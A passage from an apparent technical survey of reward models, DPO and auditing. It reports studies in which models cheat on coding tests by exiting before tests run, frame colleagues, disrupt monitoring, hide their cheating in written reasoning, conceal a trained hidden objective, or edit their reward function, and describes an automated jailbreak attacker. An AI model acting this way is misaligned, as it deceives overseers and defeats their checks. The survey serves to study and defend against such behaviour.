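|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | 3.0 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0 |
| Late | 2.4 | 2.4 |

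The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.5, although every contribution is correct. The early part has a large effect because later parts depend on it, and the middle part has no effect because the network contains a backup. Nadaf attributes the results in the real models to the same kinds of dependence and redundancy.

This can't be the whole explanation. Only the rescaling and the weighted sum come after the last MLP, so no later part can compensate for a change to it. In the toy model, removing the late part lowers the score by exactly its contribution. Skywork's last MLP should behave roughly the same way, so part of the mismatch may come from the rescaling or from how Nadaf measured the two quantities. The effect of 30.31 is also suspiciously large, because the two answers in a helpfulness pair differ by only 6.4 points on average. Mixing activity from two texts can put a network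 into a state that no real text would produce.

The correlations are also much less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Nadaf measured contributions on all 695 pairs but compared them with effects on only three pairs per model. Patching all 64 parts takes about 30 minutes per pair, so testing every pair on one chip would take two weeks for each model.

Even so, the reasoning behind the negative result doesn't depend on the exact correlations. The last step of a reward model is transparent because a reviewer can list what each part added to the score. But the list doesn't show which parts the score depends on, or what would happen if a developer changed one.

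Labels for directions inside the network need similar caution. Nadaf derived a direction for each of six concepts by comparing the model's activity on contrasting texts, then added each direction to the model's activity. In Skywork, the direction for confidence raised the score, but so did the direction for hedging, which is nearly its opposite. The two directions probably share something that neither label describes.

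Sparse autoencoders split a reward model's internal activity into features instead of layers. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with an autoencoder built in, so that a reviewer can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in an existing reward model. When the features come from the last layer, as in Beigi and colleagues' scorecard of a reconstructed reward, removing a feature changes the score by that feature's contribution. But editing the text to remove what the feature's label describes may change many other features too.

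### Removing a bias with a linear edit

If a bias corresponds to one direction in the hidden representation, a developer may be able to remove it without retraining the model. *One Bias After Another* tests this on the five reward models in which it found biases. To find the direction for length, for example, the team averaged the representations of long correct answers and of short correct answers and took the difference. Scaled to length 1, this is the direction $p$. The edit subtracts the part of each representation that lies along it:

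$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a value of 1 removes that part completely. Because the score is a weighted sum of $h$, the edit changes it by a simple amount:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$$

The change is large only if the text has a lot of the feature and the final weights count it strongly for or against an answer.

| Bias | What the team found | Result of the linear edit |
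|---|---|---|
| Length | An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalized them even when they were correct | Smaller in the older model and the newer ones |
| Dislike of uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt | Smaller in all five models |
| Position | Preferences varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the answer | Smaller in three of the five models |
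| Agreement with the user | Models favoured a wrong answer suggested by the user in 24% to 63% of cases | No reduction without a loss elsewhere |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlations on average, but up to 0.4 for some models | The team considers it too mixed up with content for a linear edit |

The length result shows that correcting a bias can create the opposite bias. Developers trained the newer models on data chosen to prevent a preference for long answers, and some of these models then preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

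The test for agreement used only questions where the reward model had ranked the correct answer first before the user suggested one, so preferring the user's wrong answer was clearly a mistake. The edit could make the models agree less with wrong suggestions, but it also made them agree less with correct ones or caused other problems. The direction for agreement evidently carries useful information as well as the bias.

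Even when a bias responds to a linear edit, the edit needs the right strength. In one test, the team measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for a label of low, medium or high confidence and whether the answer was correct. For a Skywork model based on Qwen, an edit with $\alpha = 1$ raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha = 1.5$ lowered it to 0.01. For the Skywork model based on Llama, $\alpha = 1$ lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. A developer would therefore have to test the edit on each reward model separately.

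Applied together, the edits for length, position and uncertainty reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% across the five models on RewardBench 2. The team's statistical test rules out a loss of 5 points or more, but that margin is generous, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard. When the team used the reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, the length edit raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

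### When one correction strengthens another bias

A policy that can no longer gain reward from one bias may exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares several authors with *One Bias After Another*, tests this with a length penalty. The team trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning on a Skywork reward model's scores, with and without the penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
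|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and less accurate on trivia. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the shift. The shift probably happened because phrases expressing doubt make answers longer, and the penalty trained the policy to drop them.

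The paper also proves that a developer can't detect this problem by testing the reward model on a fixed set of texts. The proof constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test texts but different reference models, so every test score is identical. After training, one policy improves without gaining a new bias, another improves but gains one, a third gains one without improving, and the fourth simply gets worse. Knowing the true quality of every test text wouldn't help, because the policies write different texts from those in the test.

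The way to test a corrected reward is to train a policy on it, or use it to select the best of many answers, and then measure several biases in the results. Researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none came with all the necessary evidence. They also retested the linear edit from *One Bias After Another* by selecting the best of many answers. Quality improved with four of the five reward models but fell with the other.

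A reviewer can learn only a limited amount from the inside of a reward model, because an edit can demonstrably remove a direction from the representation and still lead to a worse policy. In DPO, correcting the implicit reward can likewise shift optimization pressure to another bias.

### A reward model with 19 objectives

Instead of finding the parts of a score afterwards, a developer can design them in advance. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate scores for an answer, each for a different objective. A second component, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each objective should count. In simplified form, the final score is

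$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i(x,y)$$

where $r_i$ is the score on objective $i$ and $g_i$ is its weight. Suppose, with two invented objectives, that the gate gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and brevity a weight of 0.2 for a medical question. An answer with 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity then gets 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. If a bad answer scores well, the reviewer can see whether one of the objectives was wrong or the gate gave it too much weight. An ordinary reward model provides no such breakdown.

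The design also seems to affect which parts of the network contribute to the scores. For each of four types of preference pair, Nadaf found the ten parts that contributed most. In Skywork, these were nearly the same for all four types, with an average overlap of 0.88, where 1 means identical sets. In ArmoRM, the average overlap was 0.50 to 0.58, so different parts of the network contribute to different qualities.

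However, the 19 scores still come from one large network. Each objective is named for what its developers wanted to measure, which doesn't guarantee that the network measures it. The breakdown also didn't make the layers easier to interpret, since contributions predicted effects no better than chance. That comparison is rough, because ArmoRM's final weights change with the prompt. By default, Nadaf's library instead uses the average of the 19 objectives, which isn't the score the model produces. Of the five reward models that Beigi and colleagues tried to reconstruct from behaviour, ArmoRM gave the poorest match.

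### What DPO changes inside a policy

A reviewer can try to split an implicit reward in the same way, but the result is much messier. The log-probability of a token is a weighted sum of the hidden representation minus a term that depends on every token in the vocabulary, and this term doesn't split into contributions. It cancels only when the reviewer compares two possible next tokens after the same text:

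$$\log\pi(A\mid x) - \log\pi(B\mid x) = h(x)\cdot(e_A - e_B)$$

Here $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the output weights for tokens A and B. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that for two complete answers this holds exactly only at the position where they first differ. After that, the reviewer has to analyse every token separately, in both the policy and the reference model. For a 200-token answer and a 32-layer model, the reviewer has to analyse about 26,000 contributions, compared with about 65 for a reward model.

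Starting from the equation, Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO does little more than shift the hidden representation in one direction, which is nearly the same for every prompt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and compared its final layer with that of the original model. The shift for each prompt was almost parallel to the average shift, with similarities mostly above 0.9. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model largely restored its original behaviour.

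The equation doesn't imply that DPO generally shifts the final layer in one fixed direction, which a reviewer could summarize with a single list of numbers. Jafari and colleagues note that the direction $e_A - e_B$ depends on the two tokens, so different preference pairs push in different directions. A common direction follows only with a further approximation. A fixed shift in the final layer would also raise the raw score of the word "Sorry" by the same amount after a request for a cake recipe as after a request for help with a burglary. The model could still refuse only the burglary request, but that would be because "Sorry" was already more likely there. The measurements also come from the end of the prompt, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the answer. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave without changing what they believe, which goes well beyond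 what an experiment of this kind can show.

Andrew Lee and others proposed that DPO makes models less toxic by quietening a few neurons that promote toxic words. Lee later tested this with Yang, Sondej and colleagues in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Giving the most toxic neurons in the original model the activity they had after DPO produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

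The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so the overall improvement was the difference between two large opposing effects. Yang and colleagues then copied the changes in all the neurons that moved the model away from toxicity. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two.

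Their results also partly support the idea of a single direction. Subtracting one toxicity direction from the final layer, without any DPO, achieved between half and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. One direction can therefore reproduce much of DPO's effect on a narrow behaviour, although DPO itself makes more scattered changes.

Researchers also disagree about which layers preference training affects. Raina and colleagues place the change in the last layers, while Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, finds the main effect in the middle layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Chaudhury's comparison used only 80 preference pairs, and the paper describes the model's training as supervised fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about DPO.

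*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering six training methods and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using each model's internal activity. After DPO, the classifiers did worse than before on the Llama and Qwen models. After PPO, which uses a reward, they did about as well as before. A comparison of features suggests that DPO changed the direction of many existing features. The Llama and Qwen models' scores on a chat benchmark rose slightly after DPO, so their outputs did not show that their preferences had become harder to read from their internal activity.

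How easily preferences can be read from a network seems to depend more on the details of the training objective than on whether a separate reward model exists. Two other methods that don't use one, KTO and SimPO, did not make preferences harder to read. KTO, which learns directly from answers labelled good or bad, made them easier to read than any other method did. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, left them about as readable as before. The experiments changed only small add-ons to the attention layers, and they didn't test whether the features the team compared cause the models' behaviour.

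With DPO, developers can still use internal features to correct a bias, but they have to do it during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as overconfidence and cheerfulness in 5% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. One of their corrections subtracts a feature's score from the implicit reward while DPO is running, much as the linear edit removes a direction from a reward model. This substantially reduced the planted traits.

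## Whether a reward model helps reviewers judge the trained model

Users don't interact with the reward model, so a reviewer who finds a bias in it still has to check whether the chatbot trained on its scores has the same bias, and whether the chatbot has faults that would never show up in the scores.

### Lambert's case for studying reward models

Nathan Lambert's 2024 essay *Why reward models are key for alignment*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, argues that reward models offer a new way to audit language models. To check for a political slant, for example, a reviewer can write two answers that differ only in viewpoint and compare the scores the reward model gives them. It needs no instructions and returns a single number for each answer. Testing a chatbot takes more work, because its answers depend on how the reviewer words the prompt, and someone has to interpret them.

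Lambert also complains that researchers neglect reward models. Developers treat them as intermediate products and judge them by the quality of the chatbots they help train. When he wrote the essay, his list had only about ten that outsiders could run, and none came from a leading laboratory. To show how little anyone understood them, he used one to score a sentence as he added each word. "I love to" got 2.17, "I love to walk" got −0.39 and "I love to walk the dog" got 2.31, with no obvious reason for the changes.

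He expected DPO to make the neglect worse, because its implicit reward is more tedious to use and people can easily dismiss it as a by-product of training.

Later tests of open reward models support Lambert's claim that such models are easy to examine. But his argument also assumes that what a reviewer finds in the reward model is relevant to the trained policy.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, had already questioned that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was writing about policy-gradient algorithms, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. The simplest of them samples an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, gets its reward, and changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

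$$\Delta\theta = \eta\; r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction of change that makes this answer more probable. The reward only scales the step, whose direction depends on the network. The step strengthens whatever internal computation produced the answer, which Turner describes as reward chiseling "cognitive grooves into an agent".

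He concludes that a trained system need not care about getting a high reward, and that the reward function doesn't automatically describe what the system values. The second conclusion matters more to a reviewer. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its training environment. Training then favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal. A reviewer can't tell from the reward function what the agent will do when the goal is blue.

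Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to training with a loss, which would include DPO, so his argument gives no reason to prefer DPO. If he is right, any training signal, including the preference pairs, is less useful to read.

The essay is controversial. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a later defence of his essay, Turner separates two behaviours that people call reward hacking. He agrees that language models often find unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program. But he argues that they rarely pursue the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

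Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that a system would have no information about rewards early in training, so training could not reinforce reward-seeking. But language models are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

For an audit, whether reward predicts a model's behaviour matters more than whether reward is the model's goal. Even if Turner is right, reward can predict behaviour well in some cases. If a reward model scores flattery highly, training will strengthen whatever in the trained model produces it. Predictions should be more reliable for behaviour that the reward scores directly, on prompts like those used in training, than for anything else.

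### Biases that carried over into the policy

One way to test this is to change a reward model's biases and train the same policy on both versions. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this in *BiasReducer* with a 7-billion-parameter reward model based on Mistral. On pairs where style conflicted with people's preferences, the original reward model chose the preferred answer 20.3% of the time.

Their method edits the reward model's final weights to make the score depend less on attributes such as length. With the same direction and strength, it changes the scores exactly as the linear edit in *One Bias After Another* does. Liu and colleagues combined several such edits, which raised accuracy on the style test to 56.1%. They then trained two policies with GRPO, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers. Lower numbers are better for verbosity and sycophancy, and quality runs from 1 to 10.

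| Policy | Reward used in training | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None yet | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None yet | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 | 4.01 |

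The original reward model made both policies wordier and more sycophantic. With the edited reward model, Qwen's answers grew by 11 words instead of 57, and Llama's became shorter than before training. Only the reward differed, so this is good evidence that the biases came from the reward model. The sycophancy scores differ by a few hundredths, so they are weaker evidence than the lengths.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reviewer could predict a change in behaviour by reading the reward. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. The reward was a weighted sum of a language model's grades on these criteria. They raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal ones by the same amount. They then picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trained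 three models to imitate those answers.

All three models became more conservative, even on political topics that the training had excluded. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and more harmful. Gaebler and colleagues also found from reading the weights that their reward encouraged sycophancy. When they penalized sycophancy, the trained models responded much less to users' stated opinions.

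This closely matches what Lambert had in mind, but the conditions were favourable. The reward was a weighted list of named criteria, so a reader could see the effect of each weight. Imitating the highest-scoring answers probably also keeps a policy closer to its reward than reinforcement learning does.

#### How much of a bias survives training

Reinforcement learning can weaken a bias considerably. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured this in *Behavioral Canaries* while looking for a way to detect when companies train on customers' private documents. They put a rare marker in some documents and gave feedback that favoured an odd style, such as a string of emoji, whenever the marker appeared. These examples made up 1% of the training data.

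On two datasets, the resulting reward models scored the odd style 0.48 and 0.53 points higher when the marker was present. Reward models trained without the documents showed almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the marker made the odd style about 8% and 13% more probable (log-probability increases of about 0.08 and 0.12).

The team concludes that 17% to 23% of the reward model's bias reached the policy. They calculated that percentage by dividing a log-probability by a number of reward points, so it depends on the reward scale and the strength of the KL penalty and shouldn't be applied to other models.

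The team trained 100 policies on each dataset, half of them with the documents. A test that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without the documents caught 67% of those trained with them on one dataset and 60% on the other. A reviewer who tested only the policies would therefore have missed 33% to 40% of the cases, even though the reward models had a large average bias. Testing only the reward models would have led the reviewer to expect a much stronger effect on behaviour.

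#### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a habit in ChatGPT to the model's reward. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of the word, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

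OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI removed this reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

The reward explained a habit that had puzzled the company for months, which supports Lambert. However, the investigators knew which words to look for because people had already complained about the chatbot. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, the only one to which OpenAI applied the reward. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. One likely reason is that developers reused the model's answers as training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality and still talked about goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. A reviewer who had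 read only the reward would have expected the habit only in the Nerdy personality.

### Behaviour that the reward never scored

Goblins are harmless, but worse behaviour can spread in the same way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's real training environments. The models also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

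Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's environments, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The models worked on programming problems with three loopholes. For example, a model could end the program with a success code before the tests ran. Models earned a reward for putting their reasoning in the right format and a larger one for passing the tests.

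In some runs, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most KL penalty settings. In other runs, the models learned about the loopholes from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and the prompt didn't mention them. Two Olmo models (7 and 32 billion parameters) learned to cheat in these runs, but two GPT-OSS models did not.

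The team then tested the cheating models for other misconduct. In four runs, the Olmo models that had read the documents framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of trials and disrupted a monitoring system in 4% to 15%. Both Olmo models framed colleagues significantly more often than controls given the same training with the loopholes closed.

The wider misalignment was much less consistent than the cheating. Most of the increase came from one test about framing a colleague, and misalignment barely changed in the largest GPT-OSS model when the prompt described the loopholes. In two models, the synthetic documents had already increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models or more varied loopholes might produce stronger effects, but they haven't tested this.

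A reviewer who read the reward program could have found the loopholes and predicted the cheating. Testing the program would not have predicted the models' other behavior, because it contained nothing about colleagues or monitors. In a few runs with the same reward, a stronger KL penalty led the models more often to describe an honest attempt at the problem in their written reasoning while cheating in the final code.

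#### Correct scores for the wrong reasons

Training can encourage reward hacking even when every reward is correct. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner used a form of context distillation, which trains a model to reproduce under one prompt the answers it wrote under another. Every training outcome had a correct label, but the model still became more likely to hack, even on problems from the same source as the training problems.

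The explanation may lie in how the model reached its answers. According to an analysis of the training data, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as incorrect. Training on these examples reinforces reasoning about the tests as well as the correct solutions, which is the effect Turner described in 2022. The scores from a reward model that judged only final answers would not have alerted a reviewer to this problem.

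A reward can also be wrong without leaving any sign in the training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a program, called a verifier, checks the answers. The reward can rise while hacks make up a growing share of the answers the verifier accepts. The paper considers a monitor with access to every prompt, answer and label, as well as the policy's weights and gradients. Even this monitor can't tell which accepted answers are correct, because many different assignments of right and wrong fit the same records.

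A reviewer can see from a reward model's scores what training favoured, but needs another judge to decide whether it deserved to be favoured. Wang and colleagues used Claude as that judge in their search for biases.

### An audit for a hidden objective

Auditors usually have to find a model's faults, whereas experiments on single biases start with a known one. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers built a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams knew nothing about the objective or how the model had acquired it.

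The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward, and left out the other five. This training also taught the model to conceal its objective, partly by including questions designed to expose that objective.

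The model also exploited the five held-out flaws, although it was not rewarded for doing so. It exploited new flaws described in its prompt as well. When a news article mentioned that reward models favored blocks of code, the model was more likely to add one to an unrelated answer. It did this less when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians.

In a further experiment, the researchers left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training, and the resulting model exploited the flaws much less. Models trained with the same reward can therefore behave very differently, depending on what else they were trained on. This supports Turner's claim that a reward doesn't describe the trained model. But the model trained on the documents had the objective of doing whatever reward models favour, which comes close to the reward-seeking he once thought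 unlikely, although it took deliberate training to produce.

#### What the four teams used

The main task was to explain one of the held-out flaws, the model's habit of ending poems with lines about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to connect this habit to the model's knowledge of reward models and list more than 90% of the flaws.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
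|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature for flaws in reward models | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviour in chats, then answers begun by the auditors, then the same kind of feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Answers begun by the auditors, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

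A single researcher found Team 1's answer by looking at which features were active when the model read a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Team 3 wrote the start of a private note in which the model was planning what not to mention, then had the model continue it hundreds of times. Some continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when another clue, a fictional person's name, led them to the same documents.

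All three successful teams finished by finding the invented documents, which made up about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample. The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours.

None of the teams had a reward model. The first three received the weights, the pretraining sample, about 70,000 imitation examples and about 10,000 answers from reinforcement learning. Those answers were the highest-scoring quarter, so they carried some information about the reward, but the teams couldn't score text of their own.

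The teams would have learned roughly two things from the simulated reward. It favoured 47 of the 52 flaws, or 90.4%, so a team that found all 47 would just have met the target for the list. It also did not score poems differently by how they ended, so it would not have explained the habit that the teams had to investigate. Marks and colleagues report that the fourth team couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model directly to behave oddly. Seeing that the habit earned no reward could have helped that team by giving it a reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

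No published study seems to have compared auditors who have a reward model with auditors who don't. This exercise didn't make that comparison either, and it doesn't isolate the value of training data, because the fourth team lacked the weights as well as the data and came from outside Anthropic, and the teams differed in size and experience. Team 3 provides a partial check. It had the weights but only queried the model, so the data were probably the decisive advantage. Researchers could repeat the exercise with several new teams, giving half of them access to the simulated reward and keeping everything else the same.

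#### A version trained with DPO

A later replication is closer to the situation of a reviewer without a reward model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented documents, then used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many flaws each one exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They removed every example in which any of five held-out flaws was relevant.

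DPO made the model exploit both the trained flaws and the held-out ones more often. Imitating the high-scoring answers produced less of this generalization. A model can therefore develop an objective that goes beyond the training signal even without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

The Llama model was also harder to question than the original. After more DPO to teach concealment, it almost never mentioned flaws in reward models to an automated interrogator, even when the interrogator knew the secret. Marks and colleagues had got their model to reveal information in 11.4% of samples by asking it to complete a third-person description of the assistant, but this almost never worked with the Llama model.

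Sheshadri and colleagues still found one internal clue. Of the 20 features of an existing sparse autoencoder that were most active at the start of the model's replies, one was also active where the model exploited a flaw and on the invented documents. In the original Llama, this feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so its meaning wasn't obvious. The team didn't run an auditing game and doesn't know whether the feature would have led anyone to the objective.

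This model would make a good test of implicit rewards. The score used to build the preference pairs did not reward the five held-out flaws, and a separate reward model trained on those pairs might not either. The implicit reward measures how training changed the policy, so it should rise for the held-out flaws if DPO made them more likely. A reviewer could add chocolate to a recipe, or make a poem refer to itself, and calculate how the implicit reward changes. This might reveal a flaw that a separate reward model would miss, but the reviewer would still have to think of testing for it.

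### When the policy and the reward model fail together

A reviewer who has both the policy and its reward model can also compare their mistakes. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tests both at the same time. The attacker combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request for something harmful. In one example, a supposed forensics expert asks for a convincing deepfake to show a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful answer and a safe one.

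The policy responds to the request, and another language model grades how harmful the response is. The reward model scores the attacker's two answers. There are four possible results.

| | Reward model penalizes harmful text | Reward model favours harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy responds safely** | No failure | Reward model fails |
| **Policy responds harmfully** | Policy fails | Both fail |

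The last case is the most serious, because further training with the same reward model would encourage the harmful response. Reviewers who test only the policy can't distinguish this case from an ordinary policy failure.

Liang and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy with a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The attacker found a failure 63.5% of the time. This figure covers all three kinds of failure, so it is an upper limit on how often the policy and the reward model failed at once.

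The team first repaired the reward model by training it on the failures, ordinary preference data and examples of harmless requests, then used it to train the policy. For comparison, they separately trained the policy on the attacker's prompts with the original reward model. The table shows how often the policy responded safely to harmful requests from two benchmarks, and how often it refused harmless ones.

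| Repair | StrongReject | HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 75% | 7% |
| Policy only | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| Reward model, then policy | 97% | 95% | 10% |

Repairing the reward model before the policy left 5% of responses on HarmBench unsafe, compared with 14% when only the policy was repaired. The full repair used 4,000 examples and the policy-only repair used 3,000, but the extra data probably doesn't explain the gap, because the full repair had already reached 91% safe responses with 2,000. Still, more than half of the improvement came without any change to the reward model, so a flawed reward model can be good enough to fix many faults in a policy.

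When the team attacked the repaired system again, the failure rate was 4.3%. The second round used the same kind of attack as the first. The method doesn't cover long conversations or the strings of nonsense characters that can also defeat a model's safety training.

A developer using DPO could borrow much of this method. The attacker's safe and harmful answers already form preference pairs, so the developer could train the policy on them directly. The developer could also score both answers with the implicit reward, but the same network would then produce responses and score them. If it had learned to favour a certain kind of harmful answer, it would tend to both give that answer and score it highly.

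## What reviewers can inspect when there is no reward model

A developer who leaves out the reward model still trains on material such as preference pairs, written criteria or programs that check answers. Reviewers can inspect this material if the developer keeps and shares it. Recent models also go through several stages of training, so few of them can be classified simply as RLHF or DPO models.

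### What developers report

Three developers of models with public weights describe their training stages in some detail. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, cover the models of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) comes from the chip company NVIDIA and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three start by having the model imitate good answers, and then use these signals:

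| Training signal | Olmo 3 Think | Nemotron 3 Ultra | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference loss | DPO on 200,000 pairs | None | None |
| Language model as grader | Qwen3 32B grades chat answers | A specially trained grader compares answers | The policy itself grades answers, using rubrics |
| Programs that check answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying specialist models | No | More than ten specialists | More than ten specialists |

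None of the three used a classic reward model, which outputs only a number. Only Olmo 3 used DPO, followed by reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, NVIDIA had used DPO or a variant of it for an earlier model, Nemotron 4 340B.

The Allen Institute publishes its data, code and training logs, as well as the model saved after each stage. A reviewer can therefore compare the models from before and after DPO to calculate the implicit reward for that stage alone. This is harder for the reinforcement learning stage because Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and the proof that connects the log-ratio to a reward depends on that penalty.

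NVIDIA's grader is a generative reward model. It reads two answers and writes out its reasoning before scoring each and ranking them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that such graders are harder to exploit than Bradley-Terry reward models. Even so, NVIDIA found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaker graders, so it built a new one from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself. NVIDIA has published this grader, along with post-training data and training environments.

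A reviewer who downloads the grader still lacks part of what determines the reward. The grader can evaluate answers against principles that NVIDIA supplies, and NVIDIA can change those principles between rounds without retraining the grader. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a related NVIDIA model that learned from comparisons among all the answers it had written to a prompt, with an adjustment for length and a bonus for concise answers. The reward for an answer therefore depended on the other answers to the same prompt and on rules outside the grader.

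#### Learning from specialists

DeepSeek and NVIDIA both finish by training one model to match the probabilities of several specialists, such as one for mathematics and one for coding. The student writes answers, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student $\pi$ and the relevant teacher $\pi_T$. No reward appears in this objective, but adding and subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

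$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the student before this stage. The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with $\beta$ at 1, and the reward is the log-ratio between the teacher and the student's starting point. A reviewer with both models could compute this reward for any text. But the list of released checkpoints in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* contains three versions of the model and the grader, and none of the teachers.

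#### Closed models

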